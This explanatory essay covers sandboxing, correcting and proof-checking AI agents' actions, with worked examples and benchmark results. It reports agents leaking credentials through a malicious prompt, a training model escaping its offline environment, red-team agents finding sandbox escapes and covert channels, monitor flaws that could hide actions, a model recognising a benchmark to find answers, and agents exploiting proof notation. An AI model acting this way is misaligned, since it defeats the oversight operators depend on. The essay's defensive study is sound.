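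Passwords and access keys should stay outside the sandbox, so that even an agent that an attacker has taken over cannot reveal them. When Claude Code runs on the web, it sends its changes to a proxy, which checks that they are going to the right branch of the codebase and only then adds the real credential.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the agent's user, so safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's access to files and the network would have worked.

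Finally, the operator limits how long the agent can run and needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its cooperation. In September 2026, an OpenAI monitoring system detected that a research model had got past its internet restrictions, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run did not stop automatically as expected, and about 2.5 hours passed before somebody shut it down by hand. OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central service that must authorise each job before the model generates output and can halt a job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

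The boundary must be in place before the agent reads anything. Three vulnerabilities in Claude Code arose because the software processed a project's settings before the user had said whether to trust the project. The boundary must also stay in place after the task ends, since Lampson's confined program must not keep any information from one run to the next. Agents increasingly keep notes and files between sessions, and Anthropic warns that malicious text in these would affect the agent every time it starts.

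### A coding agent that can only propose a change

Suppose a firm asks an agent to repair an online shop that shows the wrong delivery date for orders placed on 29 February. The sandbox contains a copy of version 812 of the shop's code and the software needed to test it. It has no network connection or credentials, and it closes after an hour. The agent runs 400 commands, writes 60 temporary files, and deletes a folder and then restores it, and nobody has to judge any of these actions.

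When the agent finishes, a program outside the sandbox compares the copy with version 812 and lists the differences. It doesn't rely on the agent's summary. The program discards the temporary files, which leaves 41 changed lines in three files.

The program then applies the firm's rules. For instance, the change may affect only the folder that handles delivery dates, and may not alter the tests or add outside software. If the change follows the rules, the program tests it on a fresh copy, again in a sandbox, because nobody has approved the new code yet. The evaluator reads the 41 lines and the test results, then either accepts the change as version 813 or rejects it, in which case it is deleted with the sandbox.

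If a colleague has released a different version 813 in the meantime, the evaluator has approved a change to code that is no longer in use. Althoubi's experiments with edits to shifted files showed that such a change can easily end up in the wrong place. The firm should apply the change to a copy of the new version, then repeat the comparison and tests.

Before release, the firm can undo a change by deleting a copy. Afterwards, it can restore version 812 but cannot recall 3,000 emails that the shop has already sent with wrong dates. If the firm had released the change to 1 per cent of customers first, the shop might have sent only about 30 of those emails before somebody noticed.

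The evaluator now has one change to judge instead of 400 commands, but may still be unable to judge it. Those 41 lines are part of a program, so Rice's theorem applies to their behavior. They could pass every test and still behave badly on a date that no test covers. Review also takes time and can become the bottleneck when agents write a lot of code.

One option is to narrow what may leave the sandbox. If the agent may propose only new numbers for a table of delivery times, a simple program can check that each is between 1 and 30 days. But then the agent can't repair the leap-year error, which is in the code.

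### Trial runs in a copy of the environment

The evaluator can compare the agent's output with version 812 because the output is a set of files. A payment or an email can't be compared this way, but an agent can first try it in a copy of the environment, where the payment moves no money. The evaluator can then look at the outcome before anything happens in the real environment.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses trial runs to choose between two courses of action. In its running example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C. The agent proposes paying C, and the alternative is to pay B. If the environment can be restored to an earlier state, each course of action first runs in its own restored copy. A controller then compares the two and carries out the better one in the live environment.

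The controller receives four kinds of text: what the user and the operator specified, what the agent read elsewhere, the agent's proposed course of action, and the alternative. An existing language model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and the controller adds a label for its kind, so the same sentence is represented differently when it comes from the user than when it comes from an invoice. A small neural network processes all this twice and estimates how likely each course is to be both safe and useful. Yan and colleagues train it on past cases with known outcomes, and use separate cases to set how large an advantage the alternative needs before it replaces the agent's proposal.

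They tested trial runs on AgentDojo, the benchmark others have used to test CaMeL. The controller chose between the agent's normal run and a recovery run, both started from the beginning of the task.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVISO | 87.63% | 85.41% | 0.28% |
| SecAlign | 88.66% | 83.35% | 3.46% |
| BIPIA | 84.54% | 81.28% | 0.20% |

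SecAlign, which trains the model to resist instructions hidden in data, completed one more of the 97 attack-free tasks than PROVISO but let through about twelve times as many attacks. BIPIA stopped slightly more attacks than PROVISO but completed fewer tasks. PROVISO can't complete a task if both of its candidates fail, so its success rate depends on having a good alternative.

This is encouraging but narrow evidence for trial runs. Yan and colleagues also evaluated PROVISO on malicious software packages, harmful requests and single tool calls, but there it only decided whether to allow or refuse each one, without trying it first. They also tested the controller's components on other tasks, which makes it hard to tell how much the trial runs contributed on AgentDojo. The method requires an environment that can be copied and restored, and two runs each time. Yan and colleagues trained a separate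 controller for each benchmark and did not test attacks designed specifically against PROVISO.

The main difficulty with trial runs is that the copy may not respond as the real system would. AgentDojo also avoids this problem, because its applications are simulated and a restored copy can behave exactly like the original. A copy of a real office has to imitate the bank, the airline and the people who answer emails. If a task involves 20 steps, and the copy has an independent 99 per cent chance of responding correctly at each one, the chance that the whole trial is accurate is only about 82 per cent (0.99^20). The real system may also change between the trial and the release, for example if somebody else buys the last seat on a flight.

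The operator could release a trial by replaying exactly the actions that the evaluator saw, but those actions may no longer suit the situation. If the agent runs again instead, it can adapt, but it may do something that the evaluator never approved.

The agent's behaviour may also change if it can tell that it is in a copy. Anthropic has seen a Claude model recognise, without being told, which benchmark it was taking and use this to find the answers. Tests miss some failures even when the agent does not recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use, although it had been through the existing tests. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

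### When the output itself does something

Anything the evaluator releases from a sandbox is itself an action, and it can have effects before anyone approves it, because somebody has to read it first. The coding agent might attach a note saying that the failing test is unrelated and that customers will lose money unless the change goes live tonight, and a hurried reviewer may believe it.

The firm could show the reviewer only the changed lines and the test results. This helps, but the changed lines can include comments, which the agent could also use to persuade the reviewer. A fixed form with a few permitted values leaves less room for persuasion, just as Lampson's restricted bill left less room for secret data, but it also leaves less room for useful explanations.

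Other agents can be readers too. After the exercise with the malicious prompt, employees shared the prompt in an internal chat to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Anthropic added distinctive text so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

For some tasks, the evaluator can't hold everything the agent sends out for one check at the end. An agent that books a train has to see which seats are free, choose one and pay while the seat is still available. Its requests to the booking site leave the sandbox during the task, so the evaluator has to judge them one by one. Even a request to read a page sends information out, because the site's owner can see the address the agent chose.

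### What sandboxes save and cost

The clearest benefit so far is that people get fewer requests for approval. Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use of Claude Code. Users had been approving about 93 per cent of prompts, and people who approve so many may stop reading them closely. But the 84 per cent figure comes from the company that makes the product, and it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented or whether people judge the remaining prompts any better.

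How much computing a sandbox needs depends on how strong the isolation is. Anthropic says the sandbox on a Claude Code user's own computer adds little delay, while Claude Cowork has to start a whole virtual machine. At first the agent itself ran inside that machine, and a failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside, so that only the code the agent executes runs inside the virtual machine.

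Isolation can also hinder oversight. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve records of what happened there, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Isolating models that are still in training takes much more work. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring of runs that use tools adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computation those runs use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

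### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In 2026, agents from several laboratories reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies affected. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

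OpenAI responded by replacing live internet access with a stored copy of the web in the training of its most advanced models. On 20 September, a model in training got out of this offline environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

This was close to the tightest restriction possible. A model without tools can still write text for somebody to read, but it can't run a program, open a web page or send a message. An evaluator that refuses every tool call never accepts a bad one, but in this case that meant halting the company's most important training. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

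Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. One of these used side effects on shared hardware, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses it found, and that none of the routes to the internet was easy to exploit while hiding from its monitors.

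Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, separately reviewed its internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several more vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

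OpenAI still bans live internet access during training. The models have browsers and coding tools, but these connect only to a stored copy of the web, and agents may communicate only with approved agents. OpenAI says that training and most testing don't need the internet. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) notes that it is still unknown how well a stored copy substitutes for the real web. It also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, on an even stricter arrangement in which the data centres themselves have no internet connection. Research teams would practically have to work inside the data centres, and Adler doubts that the added safety would justify the burden on a company that did this alone.

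Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restrictions, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). But OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes these research settings from the products that customers use. An agent booking tomorrow's train for a customer still needs access to the live booking site, because a stored copy of the web won't help.

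## Correcting proposed actions before they run

When an evaluator judges actions one by one, as it must for an agent booking a train on a live site, it can refuse any action it finds fault with. The agent must then find another way to do the task, and agents often fail to. The evaluator can instead correct the action by replacing it with the closest one it can confirm is acceptable.

In trusted editing, the corrector is a person, or a simpler or weaker system, that people trust. The term comes from Redwood Research's 2023 work on using AI models safely even if they might be trying to cause harm. Engineers have long corrected the commands of pilots and automatic controllers in a similar way. In their field, "nearest" has an exact meaning.

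### The nearest safe action

A safety filter is a corrector that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, it passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a safe command as close to it as possible. If *a* is the proposed action and *x* the current state, the filter chooses *a*′ to

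minimise ‖*a*′ − *a*‖, subject to *f*(*x*, *a*′) being in *S*.

Here ‖*a*′ − *a*‖ is the distance between the two actions, and *f*(*x*, *a*′) is the state that *a*′ leads to according to the world model. *S* is the safe set, the states from which the system can avoid failure indefinitely. It excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed but which no driver could stop in time.

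Suppose a car is 50 m from a wall and moving at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by 10, which is 40 m, so it is in the safe set with 10 m to spare. The agent proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s² for one second. The car would then be moving at 23 m/s with 28.5 m left, and would need 52.9 m to stop. Even if it then braked fully, it would hit the wall at about 16 m/s.

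With an acceleration of *a*′ instead, the car would end the second at a speed of 20 + *a*′ with 30 − *a*′/2 metres left. It can still stop if

(20 + *a*′)²/10 ≤ 30 − *a*′/2, or *a*′² + 45*a*′ + 100 ≤ 0.

Within the brakes' range, this holds for accelerations from −5 to about −2.34 m/s². The value nearest to the proposed +3 is −2.34, so the filter brakes at that rate. The car ends the second at 17.66 m/s with 31.2 m left, exactly the distance it needs to stop.

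Refusing the proposal and doing nothing would have caused a crash. After coasting for a second, the car would have 30 m left but need 40 m to stop, so it would hit the wall at 10 m/s. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) objects to refusal as a general remedy because an agent can cause an accident by failing to act, such as by not steering away from an obstacle.

The filter can check a proposed acceleration without using the agent's reasons for it. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying a filter doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the verification when they change the controller. A simple filter can therefore supervise an agent whose reasoning nobody understands, if the consequences of the agent's actions are as easy to calculate as a stopping distance.

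### Barrier functions, shields and backup controllers

One way to build a safety filter is with a control barrier function, a number *h* that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For the car, *h* can be the spare distance (the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance), which is 10 m at the start. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys filters that limit how fast *h* may fall. In the simplest version, *h* may fall by at most α*h* per second, where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, so it never crosses unless a disturbance pushes it outside, in which case the same condition drives it back.

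At 20 m/s, the car's spare distance changes by −20 − 4*a* metres per second, where *a* is its acceleration. With α = 1, that distance may shrink by at most 10 metres per second, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. With α = 0.5, it must brake at 3.75 m/s² or harder, and with α = 2 it may still coast. Coasting for a whole second would be unsafe, but the filter recalculates continually and would start braking before the second was up.

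The choice of α therefore determines how early the filter intervenes. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) write in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* that many filters for industrial machines typically intervene only at the edge of the safe set. They propose a filter whose timing engineers can adjust with a single setting.

Ames and colleagues also combine a safety condition with a goal. When the two conflict, the filter relaxes the goal and keeps the safety condition. An adaptive cruise control, for example, drops below the driver's chosen speed to keep its distance from the car in front.

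Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute a shield before training begins, using a specification of what must never happen and a rough model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment responds in any way the model allows. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still avoid every forbidden state, however the environment responds.

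In one example, a 100-litre hot water tank must neither overflow nor run dry. While its valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in every second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add 6 more. Within these limits, the agent can learn whatever schedule uses the least energy.

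A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can correct the agent's choice before it runs. For actions such as opening or closing a valve, there is no useful measure of distance that would let the shield substitute the nearest safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent rank several actions by preference. The shield takes the first safe one, and picks a safe action itself only if all the ranked actions are unsafe. An agent trained this way may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

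The Simplex architecture switches to a backup controller instead of looking for a nearby action. The main controller stays in charge while a monitor checks whether the backup could still rescue the system, and a switch hands over control before rescue becomes impossible. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system of this kind on F-16 fighter jets. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

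The F-16 system has only this one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from training. Switching to a backup is simpler than searching for the nearest safe action, but more abrupt. In the car, a backup that can only brake fully would apply −5 m/s², although −2.34 m/s² would be enough.

### A correct model and a way out

Each of these methods relies on a world model, and its guarantee can fail if that model is wrong. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It could still stop just before the wall by braking fully at once. But a filter that assumes 5 m/s² will choose −2.34 m/s² for the first second, and the car will then hit the wall at almost 8 m/s. Assuming the weakest possible braking would prevent this, but the car would then brake earlier than necessary on every dry road.

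The sensors also have to be accurate. If an F-16's navigation system failed, an automatic recovery could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore required the system not to start a recovery when a component it depends on has failed.

The methods also need a safe fallback, because the safe set consists of states from which some fallback works. A car can stop, an aircraft can circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Even with a fallback, requirements may conflict so that no permitted action satisfies all of them. For one class of systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that show in advance where a correction will always exist. Where that isn't guaranteed, somebody has to choose a default action to use when no correction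 exists.

The fallback can come from an untrusted source. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which an unverified program proposes escape routes and a monitor accepts only those that reach a safe state in simulation. If the program finds no new route, the system follows the last one the monitor accepted. An office agent could similarly propose a way to undo each of its actions, so long as the evaluator can check that the undo method works.

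### Performance lost to corrections

A corrector has little downside if it rarely steps in unnecessarily. The F-16 system's designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, and this ranking proved critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot thought a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers measured when pilots would pull up on their own and set the system to act only after that point, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

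Badly chosen rules have caused much larger losses in recent tests of language-model agents. Zhao and colleagues tested MetaAct, which derives its rules from recorded runs, alongside the guards AgentSpec and OntoGuard, which check each proposed action against rules fixed in advance. On 134 simulated household tasks, an ordinary agent succeeded 85 per cent of the time. The success rate fell to 34 per cent with AgentSpec and 30 per cent with OntoGuard, but rose to 96 per cent with MetaAct.

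The results differed on 60 crafting tasks, where the ordinary agent succeeded on 67 per cent, AgentSpec on 23 per cent and OntoGuard on 78 per cent. Checking every action therefore doesn't have to reduce performance, and how well the rules fit the task seems to matter more. However, Zhao and colleagues set up both rival guards themselves, and the guards' developers might have achieved better results.

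### When the action is an email or a payment

There is no agreed way to measure how different two of an office agent's actions are. Two bank transfers whose account numbers differ by one digit are nearly identical as text, but one may pay the supplier and the other a stranger. Two emails with hardly a word in common may have the same effect. The evaluator could compare effects instead of wording, but it would need a world model of the office to predict them.

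Pandya and colleagues train a replacement for this missing model. They define failure by outcomes, such as a bank balance below the user's monthly living costs. A language model learns in simulation to estimate, for each proposed action, how far from failure the agent can stay if it acts as safely as possible from then on. If the model estimates that an action would make failure unavoidable, a fallback policy replaces it with the safest action the policy can find. This replacement step resembles the switch in the Simplex architecture and needs no measure of closeness.

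In tests on simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the method reportedly improved safety over refusal without reducing task performance. But the estimate is learned, so it can be wrong without warning. It also covers only the kinds of failure that the simulation includes.

A corrector without such a simulation can edit the action directly. A trusted model might delete a sentence that reveals a confidential price from an email and send the rest. Direct editing works on any action, but the corrector has to understand the whole email to know whether the edited version still makes sense. The agent also has to learn which version was sent, or it will base its next steps on the original. Shields deal with this by reporting the executed action to the agent.

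The operator can make editing easier by requiring actions to follow a template with fixed fields, such as the recipient, amount and date of a payment. Each field can have its own permitted range and its own measure of how close two values are. If the amount is 510 euros and the limit is 500, the nearest permitted value is 500, though that isn't necessarily useful. Often the corrector can do better by copying the right value from a trusted record, such as an invoice. However, the corrector can change only what has a field, and many useful actions don't fit a template.

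The corrector can also return the action with comments and let the agent revise it. The agent has its own plan to work from, so it is more likely than the corrector to find a correction that still serves the plan. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini on 60 ScienceWorld runs, Zhao and colleagues found that blocking forbidden actions raised scores most when the agent also received a message about the rule. But the evaluator has to check the revised action too, and the agent can learn from the comments what the evaluator will let through.

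### JevAct

*Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, a system that sends an agent's proposed actions back to it with comments. Before the agent starts work, a language model turns the company's written policy into yes/no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and code that checks facts in the company's records. JevAct then intercepts calls that change something, such as a booking. For some tasks it also intercepts the agent's attempts to give up. All other actions run unchecked.

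The code handles dates, amounts and counts. For example, if an airline's agent tries to charge a customer for a suitcase that her gold membership includes, the code calculates that the number of paid bags should be 0, not 1. A separate model called Kev handles questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed a cancellation. Kev outputs probabilities rather than text, and JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5 per cent or less.

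JevAct discards the call, tells the agent what is wrong and asks for a new proposal. It doesn't change the number of bags itself, although the code has already calculated the correct one. After two revisions, the next proposal runs without a check. This prevents endless blocking but makes JevAct unsound, because an agent that keeps proposing a bad action will eventually carry it out.

The tests ran eleven language models with and without JevAct, though not every model on every benchmark. Two of the benchmarks come from τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers with bookings (Airline) or phone troubleshooting (Telecom). BFCL tests whether a model calls the right functions over several turns. It has no written policy, so JevAct used two general checks there. Each agent attempted every task three times.

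| Benchmark | Models | Average change in tasks solved all three times | Average change in tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 8 | +16.9 points (all rose) | +16.0 points (all rose) |
| BFCL | 9 | +3.2 points (all rose) | +0.5 points (4 rose, 5 fell) |
| Airline | 6 | +3.0 points (4 rose, 2 fell) | +5.0 points (4 rose, 1 fell) |

When GPT-4.1 played the customer, the gains on Telecom were large and consistent, probably because agents there often stop too early and JevAct shows them which steps they have not tried. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tasks solved all three times rose from 39.5 to 80.7 per cent. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer, the gain disappeared (a change of −1.8 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −7.9 to +4.4).

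On BFCL, every model became more consistent, but for five of the nine, the share of tasks solved at least once fell by 0.2 to 3.6 points. JevAct may have prevented some of these models' occasional successes, though drops this small could also be chance. Airline has only 50 tasks, so one task changes a score by 2 points.

Some of the benefit may come from giving the agent a second chance. In a single trial on Airline, GPT-4.1 solved 50 per cent of tasks alone and 72 per cent with JevAct. Sending back every change once, without checking it, left the result at 50 per cent, so the checks mattered for this model. Most of the gain came from the code, since GPT-4.1 solved 68 per cent of tasks with the code but not Kev's questions, and 57 per cent with the questions but not the code. For gpt-oss-120b, however, sending back every change raised the share of tasks solved all three times from 32 to 42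 per cent, and flagging changes at random raised it as much, as did the full system.

### How a correction can go wrong

A correction can remove what made the action useful. If an agent proposes to pay an 800-euro invoice and the corrector lowers the payment to the 500-euro limit, the invoice is still not fully paid and the supplier may not ship the goods. Refusing the payment would have been better, because the agent could then have asked somebody to approve the full amount.

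A correction that is safe on its own can also make the overall plan fail. For example, a robot may be heading for a goal directly behind a pillar. Near the pillar, the filter cancels the robot's forward motion because stopping is the smallest change that avoids a collision. Each time the robot proposes to move forward, the filter stops it, so it never reaches the goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such standstills, along with cases in which the filtered system circles endlessly or drifts away without limit. Similarly, a corrector that moves a hotel booking to a cheaper night may leave a traveller with a room on one date and a flight on another.

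Several correctors can also interfere with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to enter forbidden airspace. If separate systems handle the two dangers, the one that avoids the ground may steer the aircraft into the forbidden airspace. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it takes more time and money to build.

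Finally, the corrector may be unable to recognize a flaw. JevAct's developers tested Kev's questions on 260 Airline calls, of which 101 were wrong. Kev flagged 32 of the wrong calls and only 2 of the 159 correct ones. More accurate answers would not have caught all the rest, because 42 of the wrong calls broke no rule that the questions check. The questions cover the airline's policy but not the customer's request, so they can miss a booking for the wrong flight.

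A weaker corrector misses more wrong calls. On the calls with the longest records, a version of Kev about a third the size caught 2 of 32 wrong calls, while the full version caught 11. JevAct lets an action run unless it finds a definite fault, whereas the car's filter would stop any action it couldn't show to be safe. As a result, most of the wrong calls that Kev fails to interpret correctly go ahead.

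## Requiring a proof with each action

An evaluator can refuse every action that doesn't come with a proof that the action obeys the rules, whereas JevAct stops an action only if it finds a definite fault. Each proof is written in a formal language, and each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, so a program can check it line by line.

"Proof" sometimes has a weaker meaning. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) uses it for approval receipts and records that let somebody replay what happened. These help establish afterwards who authorised an action, but they don't show what an action will do.

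### Finding a proof and checking one

Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), proposed that programs from untrusted sources carry safety proofs. The computer that will run the program, called the host, has a safety policy, such as a rule that programs may read only certain parts of memory. The host uses the program and the policy to derive a formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The program's author must prove this formula and send the proof with the program. The host checks the proof, which is quick, and runs the program if the proof is correct. It doesn't have to trust the author or consult anyone else. An attacker gains nothing by attaching an old proof to a modified program, because the host derives the formula from the program it receives.

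The eBPF verifier, by contrast, mostly has to find its own proof that a program is safe, and it rejects some safe programs because it can't find one.

Finding an answer can take much more work than checking it. For example, a computer that divides 8,051 by each prime in turn finds a factor, 83, on the 23rd attempt. Given the factors 83 and 97, anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 8,051 is not prime.

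The difference between finding and checking is usually far larger for proofs. If a proof needs 20 steps and each step offers 10 rules to choose from, there are 10^20 possible sequences, and perhaps only a few reach the goal. The checker reads only the 20 steps it receives. Good provers narrow the search, but no program can determine for every formula whether it has a proof.

With this division of labour, only the checker has to be reliable. The agent can get its proofs from a language model that is wrong nine times out of ten, and the failed attempts will take time but won't let a bad action through. But the evaluator also rejects every good action whose proof the agent can't find.

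### A contract that every tool call must keep

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's tool calls. Two parties, such as a customer and a company that provides an agent, first agree on a contract in a formal language. The central part of the contract is a condition *C* that the state must satisfy at every moment until the contract closes. The state is a record of the facts that matter to the contract, such as how much money the agent has committed.

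Each tool comes with a model of every state a call could lead to, including intermediate states, failures, and changes other people make during the call. For example, a booking may succeed, fail or get stuck halfway, and new mail may arrive while the agent waits. The model may include states that never occur, but it must not leave out any that could.

The agent sees only part of the state, called its view. To make a call, it has to prove that

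for every state *s* that fits the view and satisfies *C*, and every state *s*′ that the call could reach from *s*, *s*′ satisfies *C*.

If the agent doesn't know whether an account holds 300 or 400 euros, the call has to be acceptable in both cases. The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome for the call. Otherwise a call that the model doesn't cover would pass, because a claim about every outcome is trivially true when there are none.

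A program called the Airlock sits between the agent and the tools. It uses the contract, the tool models and the view to work out the statement that must be proved, and makes the call only if the proof is correct. The agent must not be able to influence this statement. Ciliberto and colleagues note that agents have exploited a system for submitting proofs by changing the notation. An agent could do this to turn the statement into "true", which it could easily prove without establishing anything about the call.

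When a proof fails, the Airlock returns an error message, and the agent can repair the proof or try something else. Because the agent proves one call at a time, it can also change its plan after each result, unlike an agent whose plan CaMeL has fixed in advance.

A contract can also have a goal. The customer deposits a payment with the Airlock in advance, and the agent collects it by calling a settlement tool, which requires a proof that the agent has reached the goal. Once the agent provides that proof, the customer can't withhold the payment. If the deadline passes first, the Airlock closes the contract and returns the deposit.

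### A trip with a 2,000-euro budget

In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which works for the agency. The contract requires that at every moment

- the agent has committed at most 2,000 euros, including fees,
- nobody except the consulate has received the passport, and
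- every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the passport and a separate deposit of 300 euros, which the agency receives once there is a hotel for each night and the consulate has granted the visa. No formula can determine whether a hotel is good, so the two parties appoint an expert, here a language model that has a fixed prompt and rates hotels from photos and reviews. Under the contract, the expert's recorded verdict counts as the truth.

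The agent asks for a rating of Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8. It then proposes to book the hotel for the first night at up to 900 euros. The agent hasn't committed any money yet, so the total will be at most 900 euros whether the booking succeeds or fails. The booking doesn't reveal the passport, and 8 is above the minimum rating. All three conditions hold in every outcome, so the proof is easy and the Airlock makes the booking.

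The agent had also tried to book Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because Belvedere pays the agency a commission. The price was acceptable, but the hotel had no rating, and the expert then gave it a 5. If the booking succeeded, the list would contain a hotel that breaks the third condition. The statement the agent has to prove is therefore false, so a sound checker will not accept any proof of it. If the agent asks the expert again, it gets the recorded 5.

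Later the agent reads an email containing instructions to send the passport to a fake visa office. When it tries to, the Airlock rejects this call as well because the recipient isn't the consulate. This check doesn't require detecting the attack or having any information about the commission.

A rule that caps each night at 600 euros would also keep the family within budget, but it would reject a trip with nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros, which total only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues use this case to argue for proofs. The argument isn't very strong, because a simple program that adds up the payments would accept the trip too. Proofs have a clearer advantage when no program can decide the exact condition in every case. Any safe rule that a program can always apply must then reject some acceptable calls, and the agent may be able to make some of those calls by supplying a proof.

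### Costs that rise while the agent waits

The state can change even when the agent does nothing, so the Airlock regularly runs a control routine that waits, corrects the state or closes the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs computing jobs on a budget *B*. Let *b* be the bill so far, *r* the most that the jobs can cost per minute, and *h* the longest it can take to stop them. The contract requires

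*b* + *rh* ≤ *B*.

The amount *rh* is a reserve for shutting down, like the stopping distance that the safety filter kept free in front of the car. Suppose the budget is 100 euros, the bill is 70, the jobs cost 1 euro a minute and stopping them takes up to 10 minutes. The bill plus the reserve is then 80 euros. If the control routine checks every 15 minutes, it can let the jobs run until the next check, when the total will be at most 95 euros. Letting them run for another 15 minutes could bring the total to 110, so the routine stops them at that check, and the final bill is at most 95 euros.

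If the agent had asked at the start to add jobs that raise the cost to 4 euros a minute, it could not have proved the call acceptable. The bill and the new reserve would have come to 70 + 40 = 110 euros, even though the agent had spent only 70.

The bill may also rise while the agent is writing a proof, so the agent can prove that its call will still be acceptable after up to *n* more runs of the control routine. A larger *n* gives the agent more time, but the proof is harder because it has to cover more states.

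### What the guarantees depend on

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the protection holds from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests and however it finds its proofs. They also prove that the agent can collect the payment only if it has reached the goal, and that a contract with a deadline starts to close by that deadline. These results depend on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions, so they apply to malicious agents too.

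| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could fail on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only correct proofs | A bug lets through a false proof about the budget |
| Coverage | The tool models include every state that a call can reach | A booking call can reserve two rooms, but its model allows only one |
| Start and control | The contract starts in an acceptable state, and the control routine keeps it in one | The control routine waits past the deadline |
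| Correct execution | The Airlock makes exactly the call it checked | Faulty software swaps the hotel after the check |
| Fidelity | The records stay true of the world | A hotel charges a fee that the records leave out |
| Adequacy | Meeting the conditions gives the protection that the parties specified | The condition on spending leaves out visa fees that the budget was meant to cover |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has a hotel account of its own and books directly |

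The first four assumptions keep the records within the contract. Fidelity and adequacy are needed to protect the family's actual money and passport. Isolation lets the parties examine the tools once and then use them with any agent, because the agent can affect a tool only by calling it. An operator would usually isolate the agent with a sandbox, so weaknesses in the sandbox could break the isolation.

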